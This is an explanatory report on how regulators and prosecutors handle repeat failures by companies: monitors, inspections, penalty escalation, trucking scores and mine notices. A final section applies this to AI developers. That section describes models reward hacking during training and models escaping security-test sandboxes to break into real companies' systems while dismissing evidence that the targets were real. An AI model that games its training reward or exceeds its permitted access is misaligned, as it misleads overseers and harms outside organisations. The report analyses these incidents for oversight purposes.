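The top row seems to favour agreements, but part of the fall comes from counting the crime that led to the settlement in the years before it. A company's record will therefore usually look better afterwards even if nothing has changed. This effect is larger when the original crime lasted for years, as foreign bribery can. Foreign bribery ended in an agreement in 38 of 43 cases, while 30 of 34 environmental cases ended in a guilty plea. Among companies first prosecuted for financial crimes, the advantage of agreements disappears, although only 18 of those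 cases were guilty pleas. Shirley describes all the results as associations, and they do not settle whether agreements or convictions work better.

### What monitors change

Some agreements require the company to pay for an outside monitor, often a former prosecutor, who investigates what went wrong, recommends changes and reports to the authorities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026) questions whether monitors bring lasting change.

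The best evidence suggests that penalties and monitoring usually don't reduce repeats. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines 193 agreements with listed companies between 2001 and 2019, a third of which required a monitor. While the monitor was on site, companies had 18 to 25% fewer violations than companies whose agreements did not require one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

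Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the drop in violations, because it would not make them rise again when the monitor leaves. Prosecutors may impose monitors on different kinds of company, but companies with and without monitors had similar violations before the agreements, and the result held when Gallo and colleagues matched companies whose agreements had similar wording. The EPA did not inspect monitored companies any less, so fewer inspections do not explain the drop either. If monitors uncovered violations that nobody else would have found, the true reduction was larger than the recorded one.

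Gallo and colleagues also used software to measure how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering investors' questions. Their answers improved while the monitor was present and reverted after the monitor left, as the violations did. Managers may have welcomed the monitor's departure, since the direct costs came to about 2% of net income and monitored companies also produced fewer patents. Changes in ethics and compliance lasted longer when the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer.

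Shirley found that monitors made no clear difference to whether prosecutors charged a company again. This is compatible with the other study, because a modest effect would be hard to detect when only 36 of the agreements required a monitor and new prosecutions are much rarer than ordinary violations.

A company's clean record under a monitor is weak evidence of how it will behave after the monitor leaves. An overseer calculating a repeat rate should therefore count the monitored years separately from the years that follow.

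### Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric

In January 2021, Boeing entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. After two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, prosecutors had charged it with deceiving the US aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and to strengthen its compliance programme. The agreement did not require an independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

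On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. That May, the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but a judge rejected the deal, partly because of how the department planned to choose the monitor. In 2025, prosecutors settled for a non-prosecution agreement that required a compliance consultant rather than an independent monitor, and the judge dismissed the charge that November.

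Whether the blowout counts as a repeat depends on the definition, because missing bolts and faulty software are different hazards, and leaving out bolts is a different offence from deceiving a regulator. The breach that prosecutors found concerned Boeing's compliance programme rather than the panel. But they might have dropped the charge if the accident had not drawn attention to Boeing just as they were deciding whether it had kept its promises. The case suggests that a company should not be left to report on itself, although it cannot show that a monitor would have prevented the blowout.

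A monitor and a judge both oversaw the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. The court fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, or about an hour and a half of its revenue that year. It also put the company on probation for five years from January 2017.

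In November 2018, a worn part on one of PG&E's old power lines failed and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The judge added probation conditions on trimming trees near power lines, and the monitor's team began checking that work, but more fires followed. When probation ended in January 2022, the judge wrote that the attempt to rehabilitate PG&E had failed, and attributed at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths to the company during its five years on probation.

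PG&E had no second gas explosion as deadly as San Bruno while on probation, though such explosions are too rare for this to show much about whether probation worked. Its worst failures in that period were in its electricity network, which the original conviction had not concerned. The gas and electricity disasters both involved old equipment that the company had not inspected properly, so they count as a repeat by root cause but not by hazard. A monitor who concentrates on the type of accident that has already happened can easily miss failures elsewhere in the company.

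PG&E might have done even worse without supervision. Drought also made fires more likely and more destructive during those years. A fair test would compare PG&E with a similar utility that was not on probation, but there may not be one.

### Inspections

Schell-Busey et al. combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections and advice to companies, was the only tool that on its own significantly reduced offending by companies, though its results varied between studies. Combinations of tools had a more consistent effect. This may be because some companies break rules they do not understand, while others break them because it is profitable. Advice helps only the first group, and penalties matter more to the second. But the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues research on public policy, rates its confidence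 in the review as low.

Studies of workplace inspections are more convincing because regulators chose some of the workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that had no inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. They found no sign that inspections reduced sales or employment.

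The comparison group was not random, however, because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its sample. They instead chose workplaces of the same type and region, some of which may have been on the list but escaped inspection because inspectors had discretion. For this reason, reviewers rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate in the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

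The same researchers later studied inspections that OSHA assigned at random. Between 2001 and 2010, the agency chose some of 13,251 hazardous workplaces, mostly factories, warehouses, transport sites and nursing homes. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

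This estimate is probably too low. About 20% of the selected workplaces were not inspected, while 24% of the others were inspected within three years. Selection therefore raised the share inspected by only about 56 percentage points, and dividing 3% by 0.56 gives an effect of roughly 5% per inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that an inspection reduces serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The true effect is uncertain, but even the lower estimates would make inspections worthwhile, since each cost OSHA only about $3,400.

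The lottery is especially relevant to repeats because the workplaces in it already had injury rates two to four times the US average. Regression to the mean would have affected selected and unselected workplaces equally, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

### Publicity

In May 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases more systematically about workplaces with large penalties. The unannounced threshold was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. Where it was $40,000, an employer with a penalty of $41,000 was therefore much more likely to appear in the local news than one with a penalty of $39,000, although their violations were probably similar.

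Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to study how publicity affected other workplaces, and found that a single press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), compared workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres of an employer just above or just below the threshold. Those near an employer just above it had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, so the estimated effect of each press release is 0.45 divided by 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations, a reduction of 73%.

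The large effect depends on this scaling, but the underlying difference seems real because Johnson found nothing similar at false thresholds or in regions that did not yet use the $40,000 rule. Serious accidents nearby also became less common.

The evidence that publicity reduces violations at the publicised workplace itself is much weaker. Publicised workplaces had fewer violations at later inspections than workplaces just below the threshold, but so few workplaces were inspected again that Johnson calls this result only suggestive. Publicity may therefore do more to prevent first failures at other companies than repeats at the offender.

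The effect of publicity also seems to depend on whether anyone can act on the information. Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that workplaces improved after a press release in areas with strong unions, but not where unions were weak. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of what their workers might demand. If so, publicising a company's failures will achieve little when its workers and customers have no practical way to pressure it.

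## How regulators turn a past record into a level of scrutiny

Inspections seem to prevent injuries, but regulators can carry out only a few. Even with help from state agencies, OSHA can visit fewer than 1% of the about 8 million workplaces it oversees, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Many regulators therefore use an organisation's record to decide how often to inspect it and how heavily to fine it.

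A past record can help regulators decide how closely to scrutinise an organisation because it predicts who will fail next. Stricter treatment of past offenders may also deter violations, even if past failures predicted nothing.

### Harrington's two groups

Companies often obey rules even when inspections are so rare and fines so small that breaking the rules would seem cheaper. The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, and *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests it.

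In the model, the regulator divides companies into a lenient group and a strict group. The strict group faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. If inspectors catch a company in the lenient group breaking the rules, it moves to the strict group. A company in the strict group has some chance of moving back if inspectors find it complying.

In one version of Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, complying costs 200 per period. The lenient group has a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, so the expected fine is 10. The strict group has a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so the expected fine is 150. Complying costs more than the expected fine in either group, so a company that looked only one period ahead would never comply.

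A company that looks further ahead may behave differently. Suppose it violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one, where passing an inspection gives it a 90% chance of moving back. Its chance of moving back in any period is therefore 45% (50% × 90%). If each period's costs count for 90% as much as those of the period before, its total expected costs are:

cost from lenient group = 0.2 × 50 + 0.9 × (0.2 × cost from strict group + 0.8 × cost from lenient group)

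cost from strict group = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45 × cost from lenient group + 0.55 × cost from strict group)

Solving the two equations gives the last row of the table.

| Company's policy | Total cost, starting in the lenient group | Total cost, starting in the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Violate in the lenient group, comply in the strict group | 599 | 877 |

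The company pays 200 to avoid an expected fine of 150 because complying also gives it a chance to return to the lenient group. Economists call this effect leverage. With these numbers, the company would comply in the strict group even if compliance cost about 350.

Leverage depends on companies being able to leave the strict group. If passing an inspection gave a company only a 10% chance of moving back, complying in the strict group would cost it 1,737 in total, while never complying would still cost 1,500, so it would choose not to comply. A regulator that almost never moves companies back can therefore remove their incentive to improve.

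Even when leverage works, the company complies only while it is in the strict group, which is about 31% of the time. It violates again each time it returns to the lenient group, much as violations rose again after outside monitors left. But if the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly, this company would never comply, because inspecting every company 29% of the time with a fine of 300 would produce an expected fine of about 88.

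Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who earned more by making cheaper choices. In the version above, the model predicts no compliance in the lenient group and full compliance in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one, so they responded to the incentives, but less sharply than predicted.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results rely heavily on the assumptions that companies are identical and that their compliance costs are known. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for the puzzle Harrington's theory addresses, in which a regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

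Mistaken findings are a further problem. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1984 model that adds a group for habitual offenders, which companies can never leave. The group greatly reduces violations if inspectors are always right, but if they sometimes blame compliant companies, every company eventually ends up in it and the regulator has to inspect them all constantly.

### What escalating penalties achieve for air pollution

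The EPA uses a similar approach under US air-pollution law. It designates a plant a high priority violator if, for example, the plant operates without a required permit or is a "chronic or recalcitrant violator". The plant then faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing its problems. It keeps this status until it has resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of basing scrutiny on a plant's past record, using data on 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Of these plants, 4.2% were high priority violators at some point. Fines for high priority violators were about 13 times as high as for ordinary violators, although their pollution did only about 1.7 times as much damage. Plants made large investments in pollution control in 17.5% of the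 quarters they spent as high priority violators and 4.9% of those they spent as ordinary violators.

The researchers used the timing of these investments to estimate how burdensome fines, inspections and the designation itself were for plants. They then simulated other policies.

| Policy | Share of plants that are high priority violators | Average fine per plant per quarter | Average pollution damage per plant per quarter |
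|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fines for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fines for all violators, pollution damage unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Fines for high priority violators doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% unless fines rose by 519%. But doubling the highest fines would reduce damage by only about 3%. Escalation therefore seems valuable, but the EPA may already be getting most of the benefit.

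These results come from simulations rather than a real change in policy, and they are imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for the average fine of $1,980 runs from $1,465 to $6,750. Blundell and colleagues could not observe smaller improvements to how plants operated, and they assumed the EPA's inspection policy would stay the same.

Shimshack and Ward (2018) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion about water pollution. They found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. Regulators needed fewer sanctions to maintain a threat against infrequent violators, because these companies rarely did anything that required carrying it out. The companies did not respond more strongly to the threat itself.

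The two studies can both be right, because Blundell and colleagues estimated the value of the whole system of escalating penalties, while Shimshack and Ward estimated the effect of one more sanction. A regulator that already punishes repeat offenders heavily might do better to use its next sanction on an occasional violator. Hunter's finding that violators and compliant companies differ financially is another reason not to focus only on past offenders.

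### How the US scores trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) monitors about 764,000 interstate truck and bus companies and scores them in seven categories, including unsafe driving, crashes, drivers' hours and vehicle maintenance. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) explains the calculations, which use roadside inspections, state crash reports and the agency's own investigations.

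For unsafe driving, the formula is:

score = sum of (severity × time weight) ÷ (average number of vehicles × utilisation factor)

Severity runs from 1 to 10, depending on how closely a type of violation is associated with crashes. The time weight is 3 for violations in the past six months, 2 for those six to twelve months old, and 1 for those one to two years old. Older violations do not count. The utilisation factor allows for carriers that drive more miles per vehicle.

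Suppose a carrier has ten trucks and a utilisation factor of 1. Inspectors recorded severity-5 violations three, nine and 18 months ago. Its score is (15 + 10 + 5) ÷ 10, or 3. If ten more months pass without a violation, all three will be more than a year old and FMCSA will stop ranking the carrier for unsafe driving.

FMCSA ranks each carrier against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst. For unsafe driving, crashes and drivers' hours, the threshold for flagging a carrier is usually 65, but it is 60 for carriers of hazardous materials and 50 for passenger carriers because their crashes can do more harm. Thresholds are higher in categories less closely related to crashes. A carrier can also be flagged for serious violations that investigators found in the past year, whatever its rank. FMCSA may then send a warning letter,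 inspect more of its vehicles or open an investigation.

The scores help predict crashes. In FMCSA's 2014 test, carriers flagged in at least one category had a 79% higher future crash rate than active carriers with no flags. But this is an average across a large group, and most flagged carriers may still not crash. In a later analysis, flagged carriers had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally. At those rates, a carrier with five vehicles has about a 32% chance of a crash if flagged and about a 22% chance at the national rate.

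The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system in 2014. It found that carriers broke most of the rules too rarely for auditors to link those violations to an individual carrier's crash risk. Most carriers also had too few inspections for a reliable score, and many that FMCSA considered high-risk did not go on to crash.

In 2017, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found the general approach reasonable but recommended replacing many of its improvised rules with a statistical model called item response theory. Exam designers use this kind of model to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In trucking, it would estimate a carrier's underlying safety from its violations.

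FMCSA developed a model of this kind but decided against it, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) explains that the model was too complex and did not identify the right carriers accurately enough. The agency instead approved a simpler scoring system that combines 959 types of violation into 116 groups and replaces the ten levels of severity with two. FMCSA had found that the exact weight of a violation mattered less than whether it had occurred.

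Carriers that the new system would flag have a crash rate about 10% higher than those the old one flags, so the simplification does not seem to have made the scores less accurate. But FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still listed the overhaul among changes to come, and FMCSA's June 2026 methodology uses the old weights.

### Special lists for mines and polluters

US mining law has a harsher penalty for repeat violations. Since 1977, it has allowed the Mine Safety and Health Administration to issue a mine a notice for a "pattern of violations" that could have contributed significantly to a serious hazard. If inspectors find another such violation within 90 days, they must order miners out of the affected area until the operator has fixed it. Each further violation of this kind brings another order, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none.

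The regulator has screened mines' records for the past 12 months to decide which mines to consider. Under one set of criteria, a mine needs at least 50 serious violations and a worse injury record than similar mines. It must also have a high rate of the most serious enforcement orders per hour of inspection, and either a high rate of serious violations or a large share of those violations involving severe negligence. The rates adjust for large mines receiving more inspection, but the minimum of 50 violations still makes small mines less likely to qualify.

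For decades, the regulator hardly used this power. It first warned a mine and gave it time to improve, and it counted only violations the mine could no longer contest. Mines could therefore delay a notice by appealing. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had a long record of serious violations, but a computer error had kept it off the previous year's list of mines to warn. In 2013, the regulator stopped requiring a warning and began counting violations still under appeal.

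The Upper Big Branch disaster shows that a screening system can fail because of how a regulator runs it, but one disaster cannot show how well the criteria predict others. A fall in violations after a notice would not prove that the notice worked, because the regulator selects mines after an unusually bad year and regression to the mean would produce some improvement anyway.

The EPA's watch list covered high priority violators that had not resolved their violations in time. Being on the list carried no separate fine, but Blundell and colleagues cite evidence that publishing it drew attention from local politicians and environmental groups, which hurt the listed plants. The EPA ended the list in 2014 and narrowed the criteria for high priority violators.

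The evidence is better for the records behind the list than for the list itself. Blundell and colleagues found that the violations a plant had accumulated since it last complied strongly predicted further violations. The prediction worked best when each violation lost 10% of its weight every quarter, keeping about 66% after one year and 43% after two. FMCSA's weights fall much faster, to a third after one year and zero after two. The faster decline could suit trucking if carriers change faster than factories, but it could also discard useful information. The figures for plants may exaggerate how well past violations predict later ones, because the EPA inspected plants more often when they had more accumulated violations.

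### How US prosecutors weigh earlier misconduct

Prosecutors use judgement instead of a score. The Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022) tells them to consider a company's earlier criminal, civil and regulatory cases, including foreign ones. They should generally give less weight to criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the conduct under investigation, and to civil or regulatory cases that ended more than five years before it. For example, a criminal case settled in 2010 and a civil case settled in 2016 would both count in full when prosecutors assess misconduct from 2019, but would generally count for less if the misconduct took place in 2022.

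Repeated misconduct can point to a poor compliance culture even if some of it is old, so prosecutors do not judge past misconduct by its age alone. They ask whether the earlier conduct was similar, involved the same managers or had the same root cause, and what the company did to correct it. They also consider whether the company was on probation or under a monitor when it offended again.

The main consequence is a less favourable settlement. The memorandum discourages prosecutors from offering a company a second deferred or non-prosecution agreement, especially when the misconduct is similar or involves the same executives. Before making such an offer, prosecutors need written approval from a senior official and must normally give the deputy attorney general's office ten business days' notice.

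The emphasis on recent cases fits the evidence on repeat failures, but the memorandum gives no data to support its time limits. Financial advisers' risk of new misconduct stays above average for years after an offence, so it makes sense to reduce the weight of older cases gradually instead of ignoring them after a fixed date.

Later policies turned part of this judgement into a rule. In May 2025, the department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that reported their own crimes, cooperated and corrected the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances, such as a recent and similar criminal case. Since March 2026, a case that is either recent or similar has counted as an aggravating circumstance, so fewer companies with a record can rely on that promise.

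### Past injuries or predicted injuries

OSHA's programme for inspecting hazardous workplaces selected those with high injury rates. Johnson and colleagues used the programme's random inspections to test whether machine learning could select workplaces better. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where machine learning predicted inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

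The workplaces with the most expected injuries may not be the ones where an inspection would prevent the most. If one workplace expects 30 injuries and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, the inspection prevents 1.5. If another expects 20 and an inspection would prevent 15%, the inspection prevents three, so regulators should inspect the second workplace first. In practice the distinction mattered little, which is useful for regulators because predicting injuries requires only past records, while estimating how many an inspection would prevent requires an experiment or something close to one.

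Ranking workplaces by injury rate can also send inspectors to places where they prevent fewer injuries. Suppose a workplace with 50 employees has ten injuries a year per 100 workers, and one with 500 employees has six. The smaller workplace is more dangerous for each worker, but it has five injuries a year while the larger one has 30. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at either, it prevents about 0.5 a year at the smaller workplace and 2.7 at the larger.

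*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, recommends that OSHA use machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. A regulator without the necessary software could probably get part of the benefit by averaging several years of injuries, since a single bad year may be due to chance. Either way, the results depend on employers recording injuries accurately, which they may be less willing to do once they know that regulators use the records to choose whom to inspect.

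### Shared faults and attempted remedies

Regulators find more violations where they inspect more, so extra inspections of past offenders can seem to justify even more inspections. Dividing violations by the number of inspections reduces this problem, and FMCSA does so in several categories. Random inspections also help check whether past offenders commit more violations or are just inspected more often.

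FMCSA divides unsafe driving violations by fleet size instead, because speeding and similar offences often prompt the inspection. A carrier can therefore get a worse score because it operates in states with stricter police. Trucking associations asked FMCSA to correct for this, but it concluded that an adjustment would not help identify high-risk carriers.

Dividing by activity can also give carriers a reason to exaggerate how much they drive. For carriers that mainly use straight trucks, which have the cab and cargo area on one frame, the utilisation factor is 1 at 20,000 miles a year per vehicle and 3 at 60,000. A carrier that drove 20,000 miles per vehicle but reported 60,000 would cut its unsafe driving score by two thirds. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, raised a similar concern when FMCSA proposed giving carriers credit for even higher mileages.

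Small operators often have too little data for a fair score. Suppose a carrier has a 20% chance of a violation at each inspection. After three inspections, it has about a 10% chance of violations in at least two of them, which would make its recorded violation rate more than three times its true rate. FMCSA requires at least three inspections with violations to rank a carrier for unsafe driving, and at least two crashes to rank one for crashes. Higher minimums would make the scores more reliable but leave more carriers without one. With shrinkage, a regulator could estimate every carrier's risk, relying mainly on the group's average for those with short records.

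FMCSA's comparison groups cause another problem for small carriers. A carrier that goes from eight to nine inspections with violations may move into a different group, and its rank can jump even if its driving has not changed. The approved overhaul replaces these fixed groups with a more gradual adjustment. Ranks will still be relative, so some carriers will always rank among the worst, even if the whole industry becomes safer.

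Records can also be wrong. Carriers and drivers requested more than 71,000 reviews of crash, inspection and violation data in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* (2026). Under rules published in April 2026, the officer who recorded a violation can no longer decide a challenge alone, and carriers can appeal twice to people who were not involved before. The Trucker's *FMCSA* reports that every state had adopted the new process by October, but no national figures yet show whether it leads to more corrections. FMCSA also leaves out crashes it decides the carrier could not have prevented.

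Counting self-reported failures against organisations can discourage them from reporting, and this is the hardest fault to correct. One remedy is to reduce the penalty for failures that are self-reported. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Prosecutors similarly have to give companies credit for disclosing their own misconduct, even if the companies have a record.

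But Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in *Profitable Misconduct* that lower penalties for self-reporting can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. For example, a company might gain $10 million from an offence that carries a $36 million fine and a one-in-three chance of detection. The expected fine is $12 million, so the offence doesn't pay. If the company could halve the fine by confessing whenever it was about to be caught, the expected fine would fall to $6 million and the offence would become profitable.

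The discount should therefore depend on the company reporting a failure before it has reason to expect discovery. The Justice Department requires this for a disclosure to count as voluntary, although it may be hard to prove what a company expected. When scoring organisations, a regulator could also record self-reported failures separately from those that inspectors find. It could then use the reports to look for hazards without automatically ranking the organisations that disclose most as the most dangerous.

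## What is known about repeated lapses by AI developers

No published study appears to have measured how often AI developers repeat safety failures. The nearest source is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 failures and security flaws publicly reported between 2022 and 2026 in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Kumar and colleagues say the registry cannot support estimates of failure rates because they have no figures on how much people used each agent.

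### The record for 2025 and 2026

The table lists well-known lapses at five large developers. A "possible" broken commitment is one where the promise was vague or the developer argues that it did not apply.

| Developer | Lapse | Date | Kind | Who made it public | Similar lapse later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Employee changed the chatbot Grok's instructions without approval | February 2025 | Breach of company rules | Users | Yes, May 2025 |
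| xAI | Another unapproved change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies | May 2025 | Breach of company rules | Users | Yes, July 2025 |
| xAI | Grok posted antisemitic messages after a code change | July 2025 | Accident | Users | A different one around January 2026 |
| xAI | Released a model that scored above its own limit for dishonesty | August 2025 | Possible broken commitment | xAI | None recorded |
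| OpenAI | Released its deep research tool weeks before the safety report | February 2025 | Possible broken commitment | Visible at release | Yes, April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require | February 2026 | Possible broken commitment | OpenAI | None recorded |
| Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the safety report | March 2025 | Possible broken commitment | Visible at release | Possibly, February 2026 |
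| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to cheat during training | Early 2025 | Accident | Anthropic | Yes, February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Models entered real systems in four incidents during tests | From January 2026 | Accident | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Google | A model entered three companies' systems during tests | May 2026 | Accident | *The Wall Street Journal* | None recorded |
| OpenAI | Models escaped a test and entered other organisations' systems | July 2026 | Accident | OpenAI | None recorded |
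| Meta | A model entered another company's systems during a test | Reported August 2026 | Accident | Meta | None recorded |

By a strict count, a developer repeats a lapse only if it has a similar one after learning of the first. xAI and Anthropic meet that test, and OpenAI and Google also do if late safety reports count as broken commitments. That makes two to four of the five developers, but this share is nearly useless as a base rate. Even in a random sample, two out of five would have a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%, and these five were not chosen at random. They are large developers already known for lapses. There have also been only a few months since the intrusions of 2026 for any repeat to occur.

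xAI has the clearest series. In February 2025, it said that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the second unapproved change, in May, the company promised that employees would no longer be able to alter Grok's instructions without review. In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a change to the code around the model. The three outputs had little in common, but they probably share a cause, which is that changes reached the public without an adequate check. The next major incident was different. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children, which points to weak limits on an image tool and not to an unreviewed change.

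The late safety reports are harder to judge. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental when it came out, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025 with no safety report, was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar dispute in February 2026. Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

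Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them, so its examples cannot show what share of commitments developers keep. In these examples, the dispute is often about wording. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to that model. OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous about when a model with strong hacking abilities needed extra safeguards.

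In February 2026, Anthropic avoided this kind of dispute by dropping its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The change is not in the table because withdrawing a commitment is not the same as breaking it. But overseers should count withdrawals separately, because a developer could otherwise keep a clean record by withdrawing each commitment before it becomes inconvenient.

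### A training fault that came back

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task. Anthropic has disclosed this fault, known as reward hacking, more than once. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did not notice reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training, and then built tools to detect it. In February 2026, the company found signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview and undid three days of training.

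This lapse had the same cause as an earlier one, although Anthropic caught it sooner. The company says it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of those in use. Some reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. During the same period, Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

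Reward hacking also occurs outside Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environments. Anthropic has a longer record of reward hacking partly because it has described the problem in successive models.

### Intrusions during security tests

Developers test their models' hacking ability by asking them to break into fictional targets. During such tests in 2026, models from four developers reached real targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and its alignment assessment added a fourth in September. The same outside firm, Irregular, had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

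Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during one of Irregular's exercises too, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* attributes OpenAI's case to the same flaws, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability.

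Eight incidents at three developers involved the same supplier, so an overseer who treated them as independent failures would overstate the evidence against each developer. The developers still share responsibility, since any of them could have checked the connection or watched the tests as they ran. Anthropic acknowledges that it did neither well enough.

Anthropic's first intrusion was in January and the next in April, so a count by date gives three repeats. But Anthropic did not know about any of them until July, so, like the companies that belonged to several cartels before their first conviction, it had no known failure to learn from. A fifth case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, would count as a relapse only if the test took place after Anthropic's discovery. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain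 that case, which suggests that the model's own behaviour was part of the problem.

In July, Anthropic called the earlier incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Its previous safety reports had described milder forms of both faults. Judgements about whether two lapses share a cause are therefore likely to change as investigators learn more.

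OpenAI had more direct warnings. Axios reports that staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before 27 June. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, the models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under OSHA's distinction, this is closer to a failure to abate than to a repeat, because OpenAI had not corrected the first problem.

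Google and Meta may have had warnings. Neither had published a comparable account when its case became public, although Meta promised a full one, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic is also the only one of the four known to have published a measure of exposure. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to an intrusion, or about 4.3 per 100,000. After learning that it had missed some transcripts, it searched about 481 million and found seven such runs in total, or about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower only because most of the added transcripts came from activity with little chance of an intrusion. The first is the better estimate for hacking tests, even though that search was incomplete.

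### Scores for keeping promises

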